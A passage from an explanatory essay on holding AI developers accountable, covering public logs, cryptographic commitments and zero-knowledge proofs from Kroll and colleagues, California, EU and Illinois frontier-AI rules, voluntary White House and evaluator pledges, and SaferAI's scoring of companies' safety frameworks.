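Somebody also has to read the entries. In September 2015 Google found in the public logs that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate companies, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec said it was a test and dismissed the employees responsible. After further problems, Google gradually withdrew Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates, finishing in 2018. Google had a reason to look for its own name in the logs, and its control of Chrome let it make Symantec's certificates nearly worthless. Few readers of a log of AI models would have that much power over the developer.

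### Proving that a company followed its own rules

Public logs are awkward for companies with legitimate secrets, such as the rules of a fraud filter. Publishing only a digest would show that the rules had changed but not whether they were followed. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and legal scholars, describes how cryptography can help.

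Their first tool is a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. One simple way to make a commitment is to calculate

c = H(rules ‖ r),

where r is a long random number. The company publishes c and keeps the rules and r secret. Nobody can work out the rules from c, and the random number prevents people from testing guesses. If a court later orders the company to reveal the rules and r, anyone with access to them can repeat the calculation. The company can't substitute different rules, because they would give a different result.

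The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example used software to decide claims. It could publish separate commitments to its rules, a customer's file and the decision. The proof would show that applying those rules to that file produced that decision, without revealing any of the three. The customer could also check that the insurer had fixed its rules before receiving the file and had used the same rules for other customers. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity.

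Claude would make such a proof harder. A large model performs an enormous number of calculations for each answer, and proving them all would take far more computing than producing the answer. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random. If one answer in ten recommended a low settlement, an insurer that ran the same claim ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one such answer, and could discard the rest. To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues propose deriving the random choices from a recorded starting number that the decision-maker can't manipulate.

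Their article describes cases in which authorised people subverted a process that seemed orderly. An employee of an American lottery association installed software on the computer that drew the numbers, then used what he learned to buy winning tickets. Election officials in many places replaced certified voting software with newer, uncertified versions because they wanted bug fixes or extra functions. Requiring a commitment to the certified software, and proof that the machines had used it, would have exposed the replacement even if everyone involved had valid credentials.

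A mathematical proof that a rule was followed doesn't establish that the rule was good. An insurer, for example, could prove that it had consistently applied a rule that underpaid elderly customers. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe ways to test a decision system for some kinds of discrimination. Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes often lie in wider social processes and not in the code.

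Cryptography also can't force a company to reveal the file it committed to. The company might claim to have lost the random number, or it might have committed to a meaningless file from the start. Outsiders would know that something was wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an authority could then punish the company and assume the worst about the missing file, as American courts can when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. The authority would need legal power and enough expertise to recognise the problem. They recommend that courts appoint technical experts where judges can't evaluate software themselves.

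### What laws and agreements add

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, gives some of that power to a state. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, shows that its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, including by insiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, such as RAND's SL3.

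SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. But the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government copied a leading model without causing such harm, the developer would have no duty under that clause to tell California.

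The chief executive who used an unguarded model against a senator might have nothing to report either, since the company had authorised the access. Two other provisions are more relevant to that case. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, and the company must send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state, normally every three months. However, the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, which probably includes much of what the military does with Claude Gov.

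Incident reports and internal-risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The public will get only an annual report without company names, starting in 2027. Secrecy may make companies more candid and protects details that attackers could use, but customers and journalists can't hold a company to account for an incident if they don't know which company had it.

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The code also asks signatories to protect their weights against theft by outsiders and insiders. Its rules on reporting theft are stricter than SB 53's, because signatories have to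 report a serious security breach, including the loss of weights, within five days even if nobody has been hurt.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, will require developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has such a requirement. The developer will choose and pay its auditor, which is normal in financial auditing but tempts the auditor to soften criticism. Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to give up that much business to avoid their rules.

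President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Earlier that month, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Both the accord and these pledges could provide the witnesses that tighter security removes, but neither gives an outside authority legal power to punish a company that breaks its word.

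| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
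| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | None |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Announced, voluntary | None |

The start dates for Illinois come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm expects the three states' laws to work as a national standard because leading developers operate in all of them. The attorneys general of California and Illinois enforce their states' laws, so each state has a separate body that can impose consequences. But the consequences are small, since a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and the largest developers earn many times more.

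### How specific are the companies' commitments?

SB 53 lets California penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so the law's strength depends partly on what the company chose to promise. Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

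Many of the promises were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. Frameworks often said that a company "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, without saying who would decide or who could veto the decision. Some companies measured acceptable risk against their competitors' practices, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking their own rules. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a reason within 30 days of any material change, but it doesn't require that the reason be adequate.

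Independent oversight was among the weakest areas. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

These scores measure companies' written commitments, and their practices may be better or worse. The scores also involve judgement, and a young industry will compare poorly with one that has spent decades learning from accidents. But technical difficulty doesn't explain all the low scores. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Companies can therefore make much more specific promises about who decides and who checks without waiting for new research, which would give regulators clearer promises to enforce.
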